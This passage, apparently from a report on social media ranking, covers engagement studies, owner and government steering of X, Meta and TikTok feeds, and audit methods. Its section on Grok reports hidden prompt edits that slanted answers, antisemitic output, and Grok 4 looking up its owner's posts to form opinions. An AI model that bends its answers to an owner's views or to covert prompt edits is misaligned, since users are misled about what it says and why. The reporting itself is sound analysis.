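As a rough guide, 0.47 means that a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no difference). Users would want to see the ranked tweet more than the chronological one about 52 percent of the time overall, and 45 percent of the time when the tweets are political.

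The ranker was slightly better than chronological order at giving people what they wanted, but worse with political tweets. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time with the ranked feed. Readers of the ranked tweets reported a little more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, so the ranker was selecting for strong feelings in general, including anger.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the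 feed did not become more one-sided. Ranking by stated preferences therefore improves on ranking by behaviour, but it can still give people a feed that insults only their opponents.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study sampled each feed at only a few points in time. The ranker also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that it first showed them.

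#### The 2026 study of X

Epstein and colleagues widened the comparison from particular tweets to the values people hold. In September and October 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and had a language model score the posts for the 19 values in Schwartz's inventory. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with how much posts expressed each value, or how much X's ranker promoted it. A negative correlation means that the values a person ranked higher tended to be expressed or promoted less.

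| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the ranker promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The ranker tended to promote the posts among these that matched less well, for an overall correlation of −0.150. It favoured posts about security, tradition and following rules, and disfavoured posts about caring for others.

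The researchers suspect that replies explain this mismatch. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. If Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, the model learns to show them more of those posts, they reply again, and the mismatch grows.

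The gap between the parties seems solid, since it appeared again in a preregistered second study, with correlations of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The explanation for it is less certain. The data on people's own engagement cover 961 actions by 149 participants. If 6.8 percent of those were replies, there would be only about 65. Posts that got the most engagement across X also tended to fit Republicans' values better, so the gap could arise even if Democrats and Republicans replied in the same way. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's claim that feeds drift further from people's values as the algorithm gets smarter also goes beyond the data, because the study didn't compare better and worse versions of the ranker.

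Nikita Bier's account of ragebait on X gives the explanation some support. According to 404 Media, he told users in August 2026 that a "15x boost" for predicted replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published weight rose from 5 to 20, so he may have meant that X added 15. A drop that large from changing one weight would be strong evidence that replies were the main cause, but X has not said how it measured ragebait.

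### What people learn to post

*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes another effect, selection, which studies of what readers see and feel miss. A ranker rewards some messages, users learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts changes for everyone. Clementson argues that this could be why experiments on persuasion disagree while the risk remains serious. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, whereas a later experiment on X did shift some opinions. Neither result shows how years of ranking had already changed the supply of posts.

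In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral, according to Facebook's internal reports. His example was BuzzFeed's own list of 21 things that white people supposedly say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals struggled. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

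Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the party had shifted from half negative posts to 80 percent negative because of the 2018 change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

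These witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own hostility. The security firm Constella Intelligence counted a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about politics and society over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence. The parties' complaints still carry some weight because they came from several countries and included admissions about the parties' own conduct.

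The Polish figures can show why ordinary experiments understate the effect. Suppose that the ranker shows each negative post to twice as many people as each positive one:

| | Share of posts that are negative | Share of views that are negative |
|---|---|---|
| Before the party adapts | 50% | 67% |
| After the party adapts | 80% | 89% |
| After adapting, in a chronological feed | 80% | 80% |

An experiment run after the party has adapted would find that attacks make up 89 percent of the posts readers see with the ranker and 80 percent without it, a difference of nine percentage points. If the party adapted because of the ranker, the full effect is 39 points, because attacks would have made up only 50 percent if the ranker had never been used. Switching everyone to a chronological feed would at first remove only nine of those points. The other 30 would fade only if the party changed its habits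 again, which it might not do if attacks also win votes.

### Whether satisfaction pays in the long run

Platforms reply that annoyed users leave, so pursuing lasting engagement ends up rewarding user satisfaction. Zuckerberg made this argument in 2018, writing that doing the right thing would be good for the business over the long term. An employee made a similar point in an internal training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

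Some evidence suggests that platforms can rank for goals other than engagement without losing it in the long run. Facebook's users were as active as before after its ranking stopped counting angry-face reactions. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time dipped but recovered within three months. Ranking models trained on user surveys raised both satisfaction and engagement at Kuaishou and Facebook Reels. By early 2019, Facebook's ranking team had concluded that optimising for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) no longer increased sessions.

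These cases suggest that companies often overestimate how much they would lose by improving the feed. Short launch tests can fail to reveal this, but longer ones delay every launch.

Retention is a weak signal of how satisfied people are. In Kleinberg's model, a person keeps coming back whether a visit is worth 7 or 1, and leaves only when its value is negative. People also stay because their friends, customers or local groups are on the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier, which is evidence against treating continued use as a sign that a service is good for its users. Retention also doesn't measure harm to other people. For example, a user who enjoys threatening a mayor may be very satisfied, but that user's retention figures don't reflect the harm to the mayor's family.

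The "bad for the world" test remains the clearest case against the platforms' reply, because acting on the value reduced visits and Facebook chose to protect visits. The data covered only a short period, though, so the lost visits might have come back, as YouTube's watch time did.

Outside pressure can change a platform's decisions by penalizing harm. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, point out that Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, yet agreed to a set of new features and settings for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost all US states. Their article introduces a rival feed that users can adjust, so they have an interest in showing that feeds are easy to change. Meta's agreement proves only that it preferred the new features to continuing the fight, and the features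 may still have had drawbacks for the company.

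## How owners and governments change what a platform promotes

Someone with authority over a company can change what its platform promotes overnight, while the pursuit of engagement changes it through many small launch decisions. In February 2023, Twitter's engineers altered the ranker in less than a day because the owner's post about the Super Bowl had reached fewer people than the president's.

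### Six levers

The number of people who must cooperate matters because any of them could refuse or later talk to a reporter. The figures below are rough minimums for a company with loose internal controls.

| Lever | Who must cooperate | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Order a code change | The person giving the order and a few engineers | An entry in the code's history, often with test results |
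| Favour or limit named accounts | One or two people with access to a list | A label or list entry that outsiders can't normally see |
| Rewrite policy | A few executives to decide, then many staff to apply it | Public wording that anyone can compare with the old version |
| Replace staff | One person who can hire and fire, and willing successors | Public departures, with effects that are hard to trace |
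| Change a language model's instructions | One person with access to the prompt | A changed line, if the company keeps old versions |
| Promote a post by hand | One employee with permission | An internal log, and usually nothing on the viewer's screen |

A company can require a second person to approve each change, but an owner can usually waive the requirement. Replacing staff also makes the other methods of control easier to use, because people who have seen a colleague dismissed for an unwelcome answer are less likely to refuse an order.

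Outsiders rarely see an owner or government order a platform to change what it promotes. An order counts as documented if internal records, several insiders or the company confirm it. It counts as inferred if people can measure the result but have no direct evidence of who asked for it, and as only alleged if the accuser has shown no evidence or the known facts fit an innocent explanation equally well.

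### Musk's posts and the factor of 1,000

Musk and President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles on the day of the 2023 Super Bowl. Biden's post got nearly 29 million impressions and Musk's about 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk flew back to the Bay Area that night, that his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs unless they fixed his reach, and that roughly 80 people were soon working on it.

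One hypothesis among Twitter's engineers was that Elon Musk's posts reached fewer people because many users had blocked or muted him. The engineers also had some evidence of a real fault, since some internal estimates showed his posts appearing only about half as often as the ranker's logic implied they should. Instead of finding and repairing that fault, Twitter had added code by Monday afternoon that multiplied his posts' scores by 1,000, let them skip the quality filters and exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding a feed.

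Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 outweighs almost everything else in the formula. On the scale of X's August 2026 weights, the flood photograph scored 0.046 and the attack on the mayor 0.080. A post with an original score of only 0.0001 would beat both, because the boost would raise it to 0.1. Some users opened the app and found a dozen or more of Musk's posts and replies.

Twitter's boost to Elon Musk's posts counts as documented, though the exact factor of 1,000 depends on Platformer's sources. Musk joked in public about force-feeding his posts to users and promised adjustments. Platformer reported that the company then lowered the factor but kept the boost. This was deliberate steering, since nothing Twitter had declared gave its owner's posts priority. Shortly before the boost, Musk had also used his control over staffing, firing one of the company's two remaining principal engineers,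 who had told him that views were falling partly because people were losing interest in him.

#### The label "author_is_elon"

When Twitter published code in late March 2023, readers found labels for posts by Musk, by "power users", and by Democrats and Republicans. Twitter officials said the labels only tracked how posts performed (Capelouto, 2023, *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm*). Musk called them "weird" and said he was hearing of them for the first time, according to Business Insider. Anil Dash, a technology executive who distrusted the release as a whole, told Fortune (2023) that the truth about the labels was probably boring.

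He may well have been right that the labels did not boost anyone. But NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that the code fed figures about Musk's posts into Twitter's experiment platform, which the company had historically used to decide what to launch. If engineers hold back every change that lowers the owner's reach, the owner gains an advantage even if nobody writes code to boost the owner's posts. That Twitter's engineers did this is an inference, because the code shows only that Twitter collected the figures. Twitter soon deleted this code from the public version.

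A filter that treats every false post alike can fail a launch test that uses party labels to require equal effects on both parties. If one party's prominent accounts share more false posts than the other's, the filter will reduce that party's reach more. Whoever sets the test therefore chooses between equal treatment of posts and equal outcomes for the parties.

Evidence of later favouritism toward Musk is mostly indirect. Fortune (2024) set up test accounts, and their feeds filled with his posts. After one account clicked "not interested in Elon Musk", the number of his posts more than doubled. Two former employees said there was "no chance" that the ranker was doing this organically. However, the number of his posts in one account's feed can double by luck, and former employees may not know the current code. A statistical study of a jump in Musk's reach in July 2024 provides stronger evidence,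 though it is also indirect.

### Slower links to rivals

A platform can also discourage people from following links they find. Links posted on X pass through t.co, the company's link shortener. In August 2023 the Washington Post reported that some of these links took about five seconds to open. According to Morris (2023), the affected sites included Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky, Substack, Reuters and the New York Times, and the delays seemed to stop after the story appeared.

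A month later, The Markup (2023) tested whether X was still slowing links to some sites. Its reporters listed 20 sites that X might want to slow, drew a random control group from nearly 2,000 others, and requested X's shortened links to both groups every hour for four days. Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took an average of 2,544 milliseconds to redirect, compared with 39 milliseconds for the control group. The delay was the same at all hours and from computers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. The same links opened quickly through Bitly, another shortener, which rules out slow servers at the destination sites.

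These measurements show the delay but not who ordered it. The delay consistently affected four rivals, and the August list matched sites that Musk had criticised, which strongly suggests a deliberate choice. X did not respond to The Markup. Since the delay happened in the link shortener, anyone who studied only the ranking formula would have missed it.

### Orders given in public

Musk announces many of his orders on X. In January 2025 he promised less negativity. That October he said X would delete its hand-written ranking rules within weeks and have Grok read every post. The models for viewing time followed in October 2026. IBTimes UK described them as covering retrieval as well as ranking, so they could also change which strangers' posts receive a score.

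These announcements are documented orders, and they give outsiders a date to start measuring from. They don't establish what happened in the feed, because an order can be late, partial or ineffective.

### Grok's changing instructions

The quickest way to change what a platform promotes is to edit a language model's prompt. X's chatbot, Grok, is made by xAI, the Musk company that bought X in March 2025. Several episodes that year showed how much a few sentences in the prompt could change Grok's political answers.

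In February, users who asked Grok about its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, against company policy, to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic.

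xAI admitted both edits. Many people suspected Musk of making the second, since he has often made similar claims about South Africa, but xAI did not name the person responsible and no public evidence identifies them. The company then published Grok's prompts and promised that nobody would be able to change them without review.

Review did not stop Grok from praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on 8 July. Musk had complained that Grok repeated the established media, and xAI had added instructions to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Afterwards, xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and later blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

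An owner can push a model's answers in a direction quickly, but not very precisely. Two days after the Hitler posts, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning, and the next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates. The New York Times, which reported this, also put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July, answers to more than half had moved to the right, while about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

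Grok 4, released that same week, showed the kind of drift seen in feeds, leaning toward its owner's views without any instruction to do so. When asked for its opinion on divisive subjects, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and had looked for its company's instead.

These episodes concerned a chatbot's answers, but X now also uses Grok to label posts as bait and to score replies. Suppose one person changed the labelling prompt to count attacks on the company's owner as reply bait. If the bait rule is live, every post labelled this way would lose its credit for predicted replies that day. The published weights would stay the same, and outsiders would see only the labels' effects because X withholds these prompts. Leibniz-HBI also finds Grok's role in ranking unclear from the published code.

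### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg's power at Meta comes from its shares. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each. Class B shares, nearly all of which he holds, carry ten. If one person holds a fraction s of all the shares, and those are the only Class B shares, that person's part of the vote is

10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

In 2025 Zuckerberg held about 13.5 percent of Meta's shares, which gave him about 61 percent of the votes. The other shareholders can't outvote him even if they all agree, and he can replace any director who objects.

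Meta normally consults staff and outside groups before it changes a major policy. In January 2025 it announced that it was loosening its rules on hateful conduct and ending fact-checking in the United States. The New York Times reported that Mark Zuckerberg had prepared these changes in about six weeks with a small circle of advisers, and that they surprised even employees who worked on policy. Days before the announcement, he had put Joel Kaplan, a former Republican official, in charge of global policy. Zuckerberg presented the changes himself in a video.

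Zuckerberg's motive is harder to establish. He defended free expression at length in 2019, long before doing so could have won him favour with a second Trump administration. But Trump had threatened him with prison, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump answered "Probably." Zuckerberg himself partly acknowledged the connection with politics, saying that the recent elections felt like a cultural tipping point. The timing fits either belief or fear, and both could have played a part.

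Secure control can also protect a stated value. In 2018, Zuckerberg made a change that he expected to reduce time spent on Facebook, and investors could not have removed him for it. A chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss would have found it harder to make that change.

### TikTok's heating button

TikTok long said that its feed responded to each user's tastes. In January 2023 Forbes reported, from internal documents and six current and former employees, that staff could also "heat" a video by pushing it into feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. The company used heating to attract celebrities and businesses. Some employees had used it for their own accounts or those of spouses and friends, and one such account gained more than three million views.

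TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos by hand, to vary what people saw and to introduce new creators. It said that only a few people in the United States could approve this and that promoted videos made up about 0.002 percent of those in American feeds. The internal document put heated videos at 1 to 2 percent of daily views. Both could be true:

1% of views ÷ 0.002% of videos = 500

On those figures, a heated video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one. The ratio is only illustrative, since the two numbers may cover different countries and periods, but it shows why a company would rather count videos than views. Heated videos carried no label, so viewers could not tell them from videos the ranker had selected.

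### Pressure from governments

Officials can use a law to order a platform to remove content, or they can pressure it informally, known as jawboning. Informal pressure leaves fewer traces, and it is often hard to tell whether the company would have made the same decision without it.

American officials of both parties have tried to get platforms to remove content. In an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Zuckerberg wrote that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta in 2021 to remove posts about Covid-19, including humour and satire. He regretted not objecting more openly, but said the decisions were Meta's own. A former Twitter employee testified in 2023 that the first Trump White House had asked the company to remove an insulting post about Trump by the model Chrissy Teigen, which Twitter left up. In October 2025 Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, announced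 that Facebook had removed a group that tracked immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted it. Meta said the group had broken its rules against coordinated harm.

In each case the request is documented, but it is uncertain whether the request caused the removal, even where the company complied, because a company can cite a rule to justify a removal it wants to make for other reasons. The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Murthy v. Missouri* in 2024. It rejected a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own judgment, was likely to cause them harm. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

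Governments elsewhere have more direct means. Twitter restricted some posts in Turkey on the eve of the country's 2023 election, and Musk said the alternative was to have the whole service throttled. ByteDance is the Chinese company that built TikTok. A firm backed by China's internet regulator holds a 1 percent stake, with a board seat, in a ByteDance subsidiary that has licences for some of its core technology, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis.

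### A government changes TikTok's owners

ByteDance's connection to China led Congress in 2024 to require the company to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. President Trump delayed enforcement and then approved a sale. The White House promised in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that retraining and monitoring the recommendation models would keep American content "free from improper manipulation". An official told Fortune (2025) that the aim was to make sure the system was "behaving appropriately". Neither statement defined its key term, "improper" or "appropriately".

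The new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, started in January 2026. According to its founding announcement, its three managing investors, Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, hold 15 percent each, ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1 percent. TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the seven-member board. The venture has authority over moderation in the United States and said it would retrain, test and update the recommender on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud.

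Retraining refits a model's internal numbers to new records of what people watched, skipped and shared. This might remove a bias that someone had built into the old numbers, but it would not remove one in the filters around the model, the labels attached to videos, or the model's training goal. New engineers could add their own bias at any of those points.

In a related complaint in May, the Democratic senator Edward Markey wrote to the venture's chief that it had not said whether it would retrain all or part of the recommender, on which data, or by when (Markey, 2026). ByteDance still owned the algorithm and licensed it to the venture, although the law was meant to end their operational relationship. Markey also doubted the other main safeguard, having staff inspect the source code. Oracle had once estimated that reviewing TikTok's roughly two billion lines would take three years. If ByteDance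 supplied an urgent security fix, the venture would have to choose between installing it quickly and examining it properly.

In July the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) concluded that federal employees could use the new version of TikTok on government devices. It stated that the venture worked independently of ByteDance and "has revised the content-recommendation algorithm". The stated purpose of the revision was to protect federal government information, so the department's statement is little evidence of whether the feed favours anyone's politics.

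*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by investors in TikTok's competitors, alleges instead that the deal left ByteDance able to push propaganda to Americans and take their data, and that Trump steered the business to "allies and benefactors". A whistleblower approached the investors' lawyers about joining the case. The investors would profit from a weaker TikTok, and their claims are allegations rather than court findings.

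#### The first week

Within days of the handover, users complained that TikTok was suppressing criticism of Trump. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, said his office had independently confirmed instances of this and called for a state investigation, according to The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). Black Enterprise (2026) reported that his staff tried to send a private message containing the word "Epstein" and received a warning that it might violate the rules. The state senator Scott Wiener said in a PBS programme carried by WEDU that for several hours he had been unable to share a post about immigration enforcement.

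TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre, which had caused a chain of failures and bugs. Oracle confirmed the outage and blamed it on the weather, according to The Standard's *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users*. A severe winter storm had crossed much of the country that weekend.

People saw messages and posts being blocked, but political suppression remains an allegation. An outage could easily explain failed uploads. It is a less obvious explanation for a warning about one word, although a broken moderation service might issue warnings at random or block whatever it can't check. Retraining is unlikely to be the cause so soon after the handover, but adding a word to a blocklist takes minutes. Sending hundreds of matched messages, some with harmless words and some with political words from both sides, would have helped to distinguish a bug from a policy.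 A few striking failures can't do that, because people notice and report the ones that look political.

Newsom's investigation was also a form of government pressure. When a platform must satisfy both a Republican president who approved its sale and a Democratic governor who threatens to investigate it, it has reasons to adjust its feed in both directions, and it may not announce either adjustment.

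### Editorial freedom and promises of neutrality

American law gives owners considerable freedom to shape a feed. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, largely in response to complaints that the platforms silenced conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion said that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expression protected by the First Amendment, and that the government may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

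The strongest reason to let owners choose what their platforms promote is that a law requiring neutral feeds would need an official to decide what neutral means, and officials have a direct interest in what people read about them. An owner's preferences may also be good. Community Notes and Facebook's demotion of clickbait both favour some posts over others, and a rule against favouring anything would forbid them.

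The argument is weaker when the company has promised not to take sides. In 2022 Musk wrote that Twitter "must be politically neutral" to deserve the public's trust, and X still says it doesn't limit posts because of anyone's views. People who believe such promises may stay, build an audience and treat the order of the feed as a rough guide to what others care about. Newspaper readers know the paper has an editor and can all see the same front page, whereas each user of a platform sees a different feed and can't tell which posts an owner has moved. Leaving is also harder for users whose friends or customers remain.

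Kagan's opinion for the Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to how users behave, without any standards of the platform's own. A company that says its ranker only reflects its users' tastes therefore has a weaker claim to editorial freedom than one that says the ranker expresses the company's views. But treating recommendations as the company's own expression can also expose it to lawsuits. In August 2024 a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to rule that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, and that the law shielding platforms from liability for users' posts did not protect it from a lawsuit over a child's death.

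The First Amendment limits the government's power over a feed, but it doesn't give companies a general right to mislead customers, and American consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices. A promise of neutrality is hard to enforce because political opponents will measure neutrality differently. Enforcement also gives whoever runs the responsible agency influence over platforms. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, under a chairman appointed by Trump, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship". Supporters saw it as protection for users, while critics saw it as pressure on companies to favour the right. A narrower promise, such as giving no named account a ranking bonus, would leave officials less room for interpretation, and an inspector with access to the live code and its lists could check it.

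## Detecting steering with outside audits and experiments

Outsiders seldom get to inspect a platform's live code or its lists of favoured accounts, but they can run audits, which are systematic tests of what the platform's systems show or remove. Some auditors run test accounts or collect the feeds of volunteers. Others assign people at random to different feeds, or look for sudden jumps in an account's reach. All of these methods compare a feed with a baseline, and many disputes about the results are about which baseline to use.

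### Amplification and the choice of baseline

Auditors often report amplification, which compares the exposure that a group of posts gets from the ranker with the exposure it would get under some baseline:

amplification = (exposure under the ranker ÷ exposure under the baseline − 1) × 100%

Suppose a reader follows accounts that publish 200 posts in a day, and 40 of those posts criticise the mayor over the flood. The ranker shows the reader 50 of the 200, including 15 critical ones. With invented numbers, three baselines give three answers:

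| Baseline | Critical posts expected among 50 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw from the 200 posts | 10 | +50% |
| The 50 most recent posts | 12 | +25% |
| A draw in proportion to each post's likes | 18 | −17% |

The same feed can appear to amplify or suppress criticism of the mayor, depending on the baseline. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used the equivalent of the random draw, which tests whether the ranker picks evenly from what the followed accounts publish. Comparing the feed with the most recent posts, the baseline that Milli and colleagues chose, shows what would change if the platform switched its ranker off. Drawing posts by likes tests whether the ranker favours the mayor's critics beyond what their popularity would explain. But likes depend partly on the ranker, so if a platform has boosted the critics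 for a year, they will have collected more likes and this baseline will hide the boost.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, provide a real example. In the summer of 2023 they recorded the first 100 posts in both the ranked and the chronological feeds of several hundred American users of X:

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification |
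|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +17% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58% |

X's ranked feed leaned left relative to an even split, with liberal posts outnumbering conservative ones by almost two to one, but it leaned right relative to the chronological feed. The liberal majority mostly reflects the participants, 46 percent of whom were Democrats and 21 percent Republicans.

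A ratio can also make a small change look large. Among Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4 percent of political posts in the chronological feed to 9.3 percent in the ranked one. That is an amplification of 72 percent, but a difference of only about four posts in a hundred. Among Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 percent, an amplification of 3 percent.

Twitter's ranker already leaned right before Elon Musk bought the company, so a rightward lean on X isn't by itself evidence that he ordered it. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* recounts a 2022 study by Huszár and colleagues, which measured amplification before the purchase and found that the ranker amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones.

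### Sock puppets

A sock puppet is a test account that researchers run to record what the ranker shows a given type of user. Because they decide everything the account follows and watches, they can create two accounts that differ in one respect and attribute the difference between the feeds to that respect. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, used sock puppets because they allow this control.

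#### X in the autumn of 2024

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 accounts on X from early October to 19 November 2024. Thirty followed left-leaning media and Democratic politicians, thirty followed their right-leaning counterparts, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed nobody. A program collected each account's feed four times a day, gathering 9.79 million posts in total. The accounts never liked, clicked or replied, so their engagement couldn't influence what X showed them.

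More than half of the posts came from strangers. A chronological baseline doesn't exist for these, because a reader who follows only ten newspapers has no chronological list of everyone else. Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts instead:

amplification = ((E₁ + 1) ÷ (E₂ + 1) − 1) × 100%

E₁ is how often an author appears per 1,000 posts in, for example, the left-leaning feeds, with appearances near the top counting more. E₂ is the same figure for the balanced feeds. Adding 1 to each prevents division by zero and moves the ratio closer to 1 for authors who rarely appear. An author who appears three times per 1,000 posts in the left-leaning feeds and once in the balanced feeds gets an amplification of 100 percent, instead of the 200 percent they would get without the added 1s.

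X showed both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts more posts from like-minded authors. On average, the authors it amplified for left-leaning accounts appeared 37 percent more than in the balanced feeds, and those it amplified for right-leaning accounts appeared 30 percent more. Each partisan account followed only ten media outlets and four politicians or party groups, so X can evidently start recommending like-minded authors whom a user doesn't follow based on little information.

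This baseline can't detect a boost that applies to everyone. If X doubled Musk's appearances from 20 to 40 per 1,000 posts in every feed, E₁ and E₂ would both be 40, and his measured amplification would be zero. Musk was among the authors whom the left-leaning accounts saw much less than the balanced accounts did. That fits ordinary personalisation, but it would look the same if X were also boosting him in every feed.

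The accounts that followed nobody come closer to showing what X promotes by default. Among the 20 authors shown to them most, right-leaning ones had 30 percent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13 percent. Among the top 100, the split was 31 to 21. The implied baseline is an even split, but exposure would be uneven without any political aim if X's most popular authors leaned right that autumn and X showed newcomers whatever was popular. Because the thirty accounts were nearly identical, they are also close to repeated measurements of a single user. They establish X's default reliably, but few people use X for six weeks without following anyone.

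Earlier audits mostly found similar results. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a 2021 audit in which Twitter's ranker showed test accounts fewer sources with a bipartisan audience and more niche partisans, and another audit that found a small but consistent skew toward right-leaning authors.

#### TikTok in the same election

A test account on TikTok has to watch videos because the feed depends so heavily on viewing. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created 21 new accounts a week in New York, Texas and Georgia between April and November 2024. Most spent a day watching up to 400 videos favourable to one party, then six days watching whatever the For You feed recommended. The team collected about 284,000 recommendations over 27 weeks and classified the politics of each video by majority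 vote among three language models, using its transcript.

Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more videos from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more from the opposing side. These figures seem to be percentage points, since their sum roughly matches the overall skew of 0.2 that the team calculated. Nearly all of the imbalance in opposing videos came from attacks on the account's own party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2 percent of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8 percent of the time. The two groups were about equally likely to see a video praising the other party.

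In the 2025 preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether Republican videos were recommended more because they were more popular. They simulated 48 rankers that picked videos by public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and followers. None produced a skew as large as the real one, and most would have favoured Democrats.

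Public data omit some of what TikTok records, such as how long each person watched. The preprint estimates that, to account for the skew, a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as comments, likes, plays and shares combined do, and argues that no such measure is likely to exist. This is less reassuring than it sounds because those four measures together explain only 5.7 percent of the skew. The 9.4 therefore multiplies a small advantage, and viewing time could plausibly differ more between the parties than likes do.

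The preprint reported a Republican "bias" in TikTok's algorithm. The version in *Nature* is rightly more cautious. It reports a "skew" and says that the data can't determine whether the ranker's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused it. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team recalls that its 2023 audit of YouTube found a lean to the left. That is one reason to trust the TikTok measurement, since the team's methods don't always produce results that lean the same way. For *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 accounts around the same election, which gives researchers a second set of recordings to check against.

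Platforms can also stop this kind of audit. Of the TikTok team's 567 runs, only 323 were usable, partly because TikTok's software detected and closed some of the accounts. After 11 November it detected so many that the team had to stop, although they had planned to continue past the inauguration in January. A platform could in principle recognise test accounts and show them a less skewed feed, and the auditors would have trouble noticing the difference.

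### Feeds donated by real users

Feeds that volunteers record with a browser extension are more realistic than those of test accounts, which can't imitate years of following, clicking and arguing. Epstein's team collected its data on X this way.

A donated feed depends on both the ranker and the user's behavior, and observation alone can't fully separate their effects. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* therefore presents its results as a description of what users experienced on Twitter, not a strict causal assessment. Epstein's finding that X showed Democrats more ragebait has the same limit. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause could be that X has more right-wing posts overall or that Democrats engage more with posts they disagree with. In the first case, almost any ranker that drew on those posts would show Democrats some of them. In the second, X could reduce the ragebait by giving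 replies less weight.

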